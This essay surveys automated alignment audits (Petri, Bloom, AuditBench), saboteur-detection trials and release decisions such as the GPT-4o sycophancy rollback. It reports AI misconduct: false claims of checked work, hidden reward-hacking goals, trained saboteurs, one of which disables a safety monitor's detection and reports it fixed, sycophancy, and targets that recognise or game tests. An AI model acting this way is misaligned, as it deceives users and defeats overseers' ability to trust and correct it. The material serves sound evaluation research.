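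A convincing explanation of the original event may not remove the concern about the model. If a faulty tool caused Larch's false claim, Larch may still make false claims whenever a tool fails in ordinary use. If the team can't reproduce the claim, its report should give the number of attempts, how closely they matched the original and what rates they can rule out. Sixty attempts under the same conditions with no recurrence would rule out rates above about 5%, but the original transcript still shows that Larch made the claim once.

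## Can AI systems do the exploring?

The accountant needed a whole morning to become suspicious of Larch's claims, and a sweep can't follow up on a strange answer. Auditing agents are meant to adapt as a person does when probing by hand, but at the scale of a sweep. An AI system talks to the model under test (the target) and chooses each message based on the last answer, while hundreds of copies do the same in other conversations.

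### How a Petri audit works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free auditing tool built on UK AISI's Inspect. A person first writes a seed instruction, a short brief much like one for a human tester. For Larch, it might read, "Play the treasurer of a small charity. Give the target some invoices and a bank statement it can't open, and ask for a summary in a way that shows you expect it to check the totals. If it admits the problem, go back and try again as someone in a hurry."

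A model called the auditor then writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, and makes up the result whenever the target uses a tool, so no real bank statement is needed. It can also rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try something else. Early versions of the auditor rarely did this. When the target refused, they repeated the request or pushed harder, which usually led to more refusals. Anthropic therefore rewrote the auditor's instructions to encourage it to rewind earlier.

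Finally, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deceiving the user. The first release had 36 of these scales, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now lists 38. The judge has to quote the relevant passages before it interprets them, and Anthropic found that this made it invent fewer details. People then sort the transcripts by score and read the most interesting ones.

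In its first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. Anthropic warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms because they depend on which seeds people chose to write. They are more useful for comparing models on the same seeds.

The most interesting result involved models that, working as agents inside invented companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic read the transcripts from one model, identified four features that might affect this behavior, and varied them. Models blew the whistle less often when the company's leaders weren't involved or when the models were expected to report back to a user. But some tried to expose a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents said this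 was harmless. This suggests that they were responding partly to how much the situation resembled a case of wrongdoing, which a test containing only real crimes probably wouldn't have revealed.

Petri also saves preparation time. Anthropic spent more than an afternoon building an experiment on whether models rely on their written reasoning, and later recreated it with Petri in about 15 minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because by then the researchers knew exactly what they wanted.

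### From one behaviour to a test set

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool for measuring a behaviour that somebody has already identified. A person describes the behaviour, with example transcripts if they have any, and Bloom works through four stages:

1. Understanding. A model reads the description and examples, and writes a fuller account of what counts as the behaviour and how it might arise.
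2. Ideation. A model invents scenarios that could bring the behaviour out, each with a situation, a user and a set of tools.
3. Rollout. An agent runs the scenarios in parallel, playing the user and simulating the tools. It stops when the target shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. Judgment. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

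The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and encouraging a user's delusions. They generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and designed and ran it all in only a few days.

| | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| What a person writes | A scenario to explore | A description of one behaviour |
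| How the agent works | Follows up on odd answers and can rewind | Runs many generated scenarios without rewinding |
| What people get | Transcripts to read | A rate to compare between models |

Larch's team could use Petri to find out what else Larch claims to have done, then use Bloom to compare how often Larch and its predecessor make the most worrying of these claims.

Petri's rewinding makes it a poor tool for measuring how often a behaviour occurs. If a behaviour appears in 5% of conversations and the auditor tries eight versions of each, it will appear at least once in 34% of audits. Bloom avoids this problem, but its scenarios are meant to provoke the behaviour, so it doesn't measure the rate for ordinary users either. The scenarios may also overlap, since Bloom can generate 50 conversations by varying only ten ideas.

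To check that Bloom measures what it should, Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to behave in ten unusual ways, such as becoming more and more cheerful. Bloom scored the instructed model clearly higher than the ordinary one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion. People who read the transcripts found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one, so Bloom's finding of no difference was probably correct.

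The results depend heavily on the choice of agent, though. For the growing cheerfulness, most agents produced a gap of about 6 points between the instructed and ordinary models, while GPT-5 produced a gap of 1. A team that used only GPT-5 as its agent might have concluded that the two models did not differ. Bloom's ranking of four Claude models by bias towards themselves also depended on the evaluating model's reasoning effort, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently the least biased. Bloom's results are therefore comparable only when the agent, judge and settings are the same.

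Bloom is also poorly suited to experiments that change one word and keep everything else fixed, because it generates new conversations each time. Larch's team would still need a fixed set of tasks to separate the effect of the unreadable file from the effect of the user's expectation.

### Looking for a planted fault

Without a complete list of a new model's faults, nobody can say what share of them an auditor found. Researchers therefore plant a fault and ask people or agents to look for it without telling them what it is.

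In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that examined the model found the objective.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same problem to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

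Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 75% of the time. If the researchers pooled ten or more attempts, a 42% success rate is rather low. The agents may have fixated on similar ideas, or the agent that pooled their work may not have recognised the right answer.

The human teams appear to have done better, but there were only four of them, so the 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The agents' 42% may also overstate how well they would do on other cases, because the researchers developed the agent using this same test. However, agents can start again with no memory of the answer, so researchers can repeat the test as often as they like.

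Bricken and colleagues built another agent for broad searches, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many transcripts that were only potentially worrying, which a person had to review. A third agent built tests for behaviours that researchers described to it, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Agents seem to be better at testing for a behaviour they have been given than at working out which behaviour to test for.

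AuditBench is a much larger test of the same kind. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. These included flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

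| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| A helper model that wrote many varied inputs (three versions) | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| A change to the model's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an evaluator who received ten hypotheses from an agent would have to investigate up to nine wrong ones, and a small team has time for about three hypotheses in total.

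More information sometimes made the agent perform worse. The honesty tool often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The Petri summaries helped it detect models that gave in to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries). But they made it worse at detecting a strong concern for animal welfare, which it found in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries and 60 without. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents without the summaries almost never raised.

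How the models were trained mattered at least as much as the tools. Average success across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a new frontier model would resemble. It might resemble neither, because a fault that researchers plant with narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually during ordinary training.

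### People and agents on the same job

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a real pre-release audit. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions for comparison. They then ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri, with the settings Anthropic would use before a release, and produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who normally does this job at Anthropic had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

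He identified all five correctly, which someone guessing at random would do once in 32 tries. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. In one transcript that gave a saboteur away, the model was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported that the problem was fixed.

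The agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced good evidence against the other two, and its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1 points. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and a scale for bizarre behaviour was particularly useful.

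This comparison is slightly unfair to the agent. All five models, including the harmless ones, were more erratic than the public version of Sonnet 4.5, and every saboteur could have been identified by comparing its scores with the public version's. On the other hand, these saboteurs were much easier to catch than a model that sabotaged rarely and subtly would be. They had not been trained to hide what they did, and they also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic.

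Reading all 2,100 transcripts at 20 minutes each would have taken 700 hours, and the researcher had two hours. Most of the time saved depended on the agent ranking the transcripts well, but somebody still had to read the top-ranked ones to get the result.

### Automated audits in system cards

Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to its *Donating open source Petri*. UK AISI has made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

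For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ran 2,300 investigations of each model it compared, according to hugobowne's *Automated Behavioral Audit*. That was about two for each of the roughly 1,150 scenarios written by people.

People also supply evidence from real work, which the audit can't. Anthropic's alignment assessment includes informal reports from people who tried the model in pilot use, automated monitoring of its use inside the company, and a review of its training data. The audit covers situations that might be too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

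The audits turn up things nobody was looking for. In 2025, the agent that Bricken and colleagues built for broad searches helped reveal that some long conversations with Claude 4 tend to drift into spiritual themes, a tendency that Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state and that no ordinary test suite would have measured.

The headline scores call for more caution. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is its most aligned model to date on the automated audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 was among the models that attacked in UK AISI's restarted runs, and the audit may not include any situation like those runs.

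OpenAI uses automation somewhat differently. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attacking models and checked that attacks from earlier rounds no longer worked. Its alignment tests also included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. These were probably jobs that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, in which case they resemble actual use much more closely than an invented scenario does. If a behaviour never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 18,000. But ordinary work may rarely give a model any reason to misbehave, so evaluators also write scenarios that do.

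*Automated alignment evaluations have a place when used* suggests running Petri as soon as a model comes out of training, to reject broken versions before any person tests them. It argues against ever using Petri to make the final decision about a release. The saboteur test supports both suggestions, since the agent alone caught the most obvious saboteur and missed the others.

### Making the scenarios more realistic

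An auditor that makes up a whole company in a few messages leaves clues that the scenario isn't real. In one of Petri's first transcripts, the messages were dated 2024, so a model trained on later text could tell that they weren't live. The auditor also wrote differently from real users, asking 5.8 times as many questions per message and using the word "curious" 233 times as often.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. People also revised the seed instructions, for example by adding names and places so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs that the target recognised the test by a median of 47.3%. The checker alone reduced them by 37.2%, and the revised instructions alone by 21.7%.

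For the sake of realism, the same changes also placed opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation and made them less obvious, so some targets missed them. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which a reader who saw only the scores might mistake for better behaviour.

Researchers have since tried to make the audits look like real use by giving the auditor real material. Anthropic gave it a store of real system prompts and tool definitions. An add-on called Dish goes further and runs the target inside the software that coding agents use, with that software's real instructions and tools.

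*Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a paper from a collaboration that included UK AISI and Anthropic, tested Dish with a method that uses more computing power on each message. The auditor drafts a message, the target criticises its realism, the auditor rewrites it, and the target picks the most realistic version. To measure the effect, the researchers showed the target an audit and a real conversation side by side and asked which was real. A target that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit 50% of the time.

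Rewriting tripled this figure for three of the four models. The figure still stayed below 50%, so those three must have started below about 17%. The targets also mentioned being tested about half as often. In a separate comparison, Dish made coding audits look more realistic for all five models but had little effect on how often they mentioned testing.

In the rewritten, more realistic audits, scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but fell slightly for GPT-5.5. These audits were more gradual and less obvious. The researchers suspect that this made the Claude models more likely to give in to the user, while in GPT-5.5's audits it mainly made the scenarios less harmful.

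The computing power might also be better used to give the auditor more attempts. When the researchers let it take up to 235 turns rather than 30, and rewind as it liked, its worst branches contained more concerning behaviour than the carefully rewritten audits did. For a first assessment of a current model, a team that wants to find problems should probably prefer more attempts, but realism matters more if it wants to rely on a clean result.

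Both the rewriting and the side-by-side test depend on the target judging realism honestly. A model could approve unrealistic messages now to make later tests easier to recognise. The researchers acknowledge this risk, and in early experiments other models also worked as the judge of realism.

### Judges with the same blind spots

In Anthropic's first Petri trial, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about other developers' models. Individual judges also weren't fully consistent when they scored the same transcript twice, with correlations typically between 0.75 and 0.85.

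Anthropic has tested its own models for similar favouritism by telling them that Claude had written the transcript they were rating. According to a summary of the Mythos Preview system card in hugobowne's *Section 4b*, this raised the ratings given by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism.

That is good evidence against one simple kind of bias, but it doesn't answer the harder objection, raised in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, that evaluators drawn largely from one family of models may agree because they share assumptions. If Claude models tend to accept a certain bad excuse, a Claude judge will accept it whoever it thinks wrote the transcript, so the label test would show no bias.

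For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used judges from three developers: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of any one judge favouring models from its own family, although all three could still miss the same problems. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI company controls the tool. This is a sensible response to the conflict of interest, but it doesn't by itself change what the judges can detect.

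Only comparing the judges' scores with people's can show what all the judges miss. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand, and Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 means identical rankings. With so few transcripts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had developed the judge's instructions partly around Claude's mistakes, which gave Claude an advantage over the ten or so other models they tried as judges.

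### Agents that keep having the same ideas

Anthropic said in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research directions from scratch, and much better at varying ideas that people gave them. Petri's first seed instructions focused heavily on dramatic opportunities for sabotage. Thousands of conversations based on them could easily fail to reveal that a model invents citations.

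Petri 2.0 added 70 new scenarios, including some in which several AI agents could collude. But people still have to think of the scenarios, which is also the difficulty with writing a fixed test suite. AuditBench automates more of this work with a helper model that gives the agent varied inputs it wouldn't have tried, which raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to as much as 58.0%. Most of that gain came from the easier models. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools made the agent do worse.

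A human tester's half-formed suspicions are therefore especially useful as seed instructions. If the accountant notices that Larch becomes vague whenever she mentions a deadline but doesn't have time to follow it up, she can describe the pattern in three sentences, have an auditing agent test it in 50 different settings overnight, and read the ten highest-scoring transcripts in the morning.

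## What decides when testers' impressions and the scores disagree?

If there is a night to spare, an auditing agent can test the accountant's suspicion about Larch before anyone has to act on it. But sometimes the release is close, the scores look good, and a tester can say only that something seems wrong. Someone then has to decide which evidence to give more weight. OpenAI faced this choice in 2025 and later described it in unusual detail.

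### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 25 April. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the training signal that had held back sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

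Before the launch, the model generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, including those for behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of the experienced staff who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off.

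None of the tests in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. It chose to launch because users in the trial reacted well. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of this behaviour could affect many of them.

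OpenAI now calls the launch the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considers its biggest mistake to be trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the testers. That is fair, but the testers hadn't identified sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, which could have been harmless. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't tell how reliable such warnings are.

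The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. A model that has learned to please people will probably please them in a trial too. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

A short calculation makes the difference clearer. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault that no test measures. Suppose also that a trial goes well for 90% of sound updates and 95% of faulty ones, while testers feel uneasy about 20% of sound updates and 60% of faulty ones. To update the odds of a fault, multiply them by

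chance of the result if there is a fault / chance of the result if there isn't

This ratio is about 1.06 for a good trial, which leaves the probability of a fault at about 5%. It is 3 for the testers' unease, which raises the probability to about 14%. These rates are invented, but the method is useful in any dispute of this kind. A score can't settle the dispute if it would look much the same whether or not the concern was justified.

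OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to treat issues such as deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good.

Outsiders would find the last promise hard to check. A launch that goes ahead could mean that nobody raised a concern, that OpenAI investigated one and found nothing, or that it ignored one. Outsiders could tell which only if OpenAI published the concerns raised before each launch and what it did about them.

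### When the tests run out

Anthropic had almost the opposite problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its safety policy required extra precautions for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Hard research tasks had helped rule this out, because a model that fails them is unlikely to manage the whole job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. On one task, it used an experimental scaffold and made code run 427 times faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold improvement with about 40 hours of expert work.

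Once Opus 4.6 passed these tasks, the tests could no longer rule out that it could replace a researcher, though they didn't prove that it could. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether there was more than a 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

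Anthropic contacted the five who had given worrying answers. It reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 of 16.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five never directly answered the question. It would have been more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, and in the updated review it assumes that Anthropic will correct it.

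METR's other objections would apply even with a correct count. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the risk would still have been large. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening that it would help decide whether stronger safeguards applied, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

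Another weakness is that Anthropic followed up only with the people who gave worrying answers. Some of the 11 reassuring answers may also have rested on a misunderstanding, but nobody checked, so the follow-up could only reduce the number of worrying answers. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people to change their minds.

Employees may also be poor judges of how much a model helps them. METR doubts that they are well calibrated, based on its randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers. In the survey, estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted on the blog thezvi, sees clear potential for groupthink and professional and social pressure.

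However, staff used the model for their own work every day, which gave them evidence that no benchmark could supply. They reported that it struggled to revise its plans, lost track of large codebases and missed the implications of changes that no test covered. These specific complaints are more useful than the vote because other people can check them. The Princeton group later found a similar weakness in judgement in its research trials of Opus 4.8.

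METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but some of the best evidence for it came after the launch.

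In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it would have one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers but didn't hold any this time, so readers at least have the original answers. Worrying answers were about as common as before, although Anthropic says the new model's gains were above the previous trend. The survey may be too crude to detect such a change.

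The survey also mattered less this time. Anthropic based its decision mainly on its experience of using the model in daily work, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, made the final judgement. Anthropic admits that the basis for this judgement is hard to explain to outsiders. To help explain it, the company published examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview finished an optimisation task and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to try to get a better measurement by luck.

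These examples show how the model fails, but Anthropic chose them to illustrate its limitations, so they don't show how often it succeeds at similar work. A model with these faults might still speed up research a great deal.

The threshold had also changed, and now concerned replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic had revised its definitions again by August. Thezvi predicts that developers will rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Some rewording is reasonable, since early definitions may measure the wrong thing. But if the same company judges the model and defines the threshold, outsiders need to see the verdict under the old definition too. In September, Anthropic still said Mythos 5.1 was well below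 its human researchers.

OpenAI followed its scores despite its testers' unease, and Anthropic followed its staff's impressions when the scores were no longer reassuring. Both companies preferred the evidence that favoured release. Two cases don't prove bias, and Anthropic did prepare, as a precaution, the kind of sabotage risk report its policy would have required above the threshold. Still, a company can guard against this pattern by deciding in advance which evidence it will follow.

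### What the EU's code of practice requires

The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may demonstrate compliance in other ways. According to the *Overview*, the European Commission can enforce the obligations from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or recalling a model, though the Code will remain voluntary.

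The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign the Code to do "open-ended testing of the model", with "a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", so a developer that ran only a fixed set of questions would fall short. The chapter also sets a norm of at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, including open-ended ones, but doesn't say how much of that time should go to open-ended testing.

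It also has no specific rule for when an impression and a score conflict. Signatories run lighter tests during development and assess the model more deeply if the results warrant it. They may release the model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainties such as whether the tests brought out its full ability. A tester's unexplained concern could be a reason to widen that margin.

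The Code might not have prevented the GPT-4o launch. It specifies four risks: weapons such as biological and chemical ones, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks, including those to public mental health, but only if those risks are specific to the most advanced capabilities. It's debatable whether flattery meets that condition.

### Three rules for a disputed release

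A developer could base the decision on the scores, or let any credible concern from testers block a release. It could also run a short test aimed at the concern, and release the model if the test finds no problem.

To compare these rules, take 100 updates with the rates assumed earlier. Five have a serious fault that the usual tests don't measure. Testers feel uneasy about three of those five and about 19 of the 95 sound updates. Suppose a three-day test detects 70% of the faults it looks for and wrongly reports a fault in 5% of sound updates.

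| Rule | Faulty updates released | Sound updates blocked | Updates delayed for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores decide | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Any credible concern blocks release | 2 | 19 | 0 |
| A concern triggers a three-day test | about 3 | about 1 | 22 |

Letting the scores decide is quick, but it lets through every fault that nobody thought to measure. Blocking on any concern stops one more faulty update than the three-day test does, but it also blocks about 18 more sound ones. That trade makes sense only if releasing a faulty update does roughly 20 times as much harm as losing a sound one. A strict blocking rule may also discourage testers from speaking up, since a vague remark could stop months of work.

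When a concern triggers the three-day test, the test has about a 10% chance (14% times 70%) of stopping a faulty update. It is therefore worth running if releasing a faulty update would do more than about ten times as much harm as waiting three days. That condition seems easy to meet for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The hard part is turning "felt slightly off" into something to test. The testers could compare answers from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. Picking the new version as the one that seems off in at least 27 of 40 pairs would suggest a real difference, since guessing would do this only about 2% of the time. Other people can then read the chosen answers and describe what has changed. OpenAI was already concerned about sycophancy, so that was a good candidate to test. About 100 suitable prompts for each version would usually have been enough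 to detect a rise in sycophantic answers from 10% to 25%.

The GPT-4o case supports this rule over letting the scores decide, although nobody can be sure that a three-day test would have covered the right behaviour. The rule would also have improved Anthropic's survey. Anthropic questioned the five worried employees again, but it could have asked them to name week-long jobs they thought Opus 4.6 could do, and then given the model those jobs.

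The rule also needs a default for when time runs out without a clear answer. A chatbot update that OpenAI can withdraw in a day might go to a small group of users while testing continues. But an unresolved concern should block the release if the concern is that the model could help someone build a weapon, or if the developer is about to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which nobody can recall once others have copied them.

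An impression should have to meet a higher standard to dismiss a concern than to raise one, because a false alarm wastes only a few days.

### What outsiders need to know about an impression

Readers can't repeat a tester's experience, but they can judge how much it is worth if a report includes:

- who the testers were, whether they work for the developer, and how many others saw the model but gave no opinion
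- how long they used it, which version they had, and whether they had seen the scores
- the exact question and the possible answers
- the original answers, with any later changes and the reasons for them
- the transcripts behind the impression, and some chosen at random
- what the team did about each concern, and who made the final decision

METR also recommends neutral wording, larger samples, and either a "very unlikely" option, such as below 1%, or room to enter any percentage. Anthropic had the power to veto publication of METR's review but made no redactions. METR discloses this veto power and hopes to end it.

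The EU's Code covers part of this list. Signatories must explain why they consider the risks acceptable, what could undermine that reasoning, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. They must also supply at least five random samples from each relevant test. Five samples can give readers a feel for the test, but they have only a 23% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs. The report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, which can ask for more samples, but the public may never see it.

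For Larch, a useful entry might read: "One of two testers, after 14 hours with the release version and without seeing the scores, thought Larch accepted users' figures too readily. The other tester had not noticed this. We gave Larch and its predecessor 100 requests, each containing an arithmetic mistake. Larch left 22 mistakes uncorrected and its predecessor left 9. We recommended a delay, and the developer released the model with a warning." This gives readers enough detail to disagree with the developer's decision, which they could not do if the report said only that expert testing had raised minor concerns about tone.
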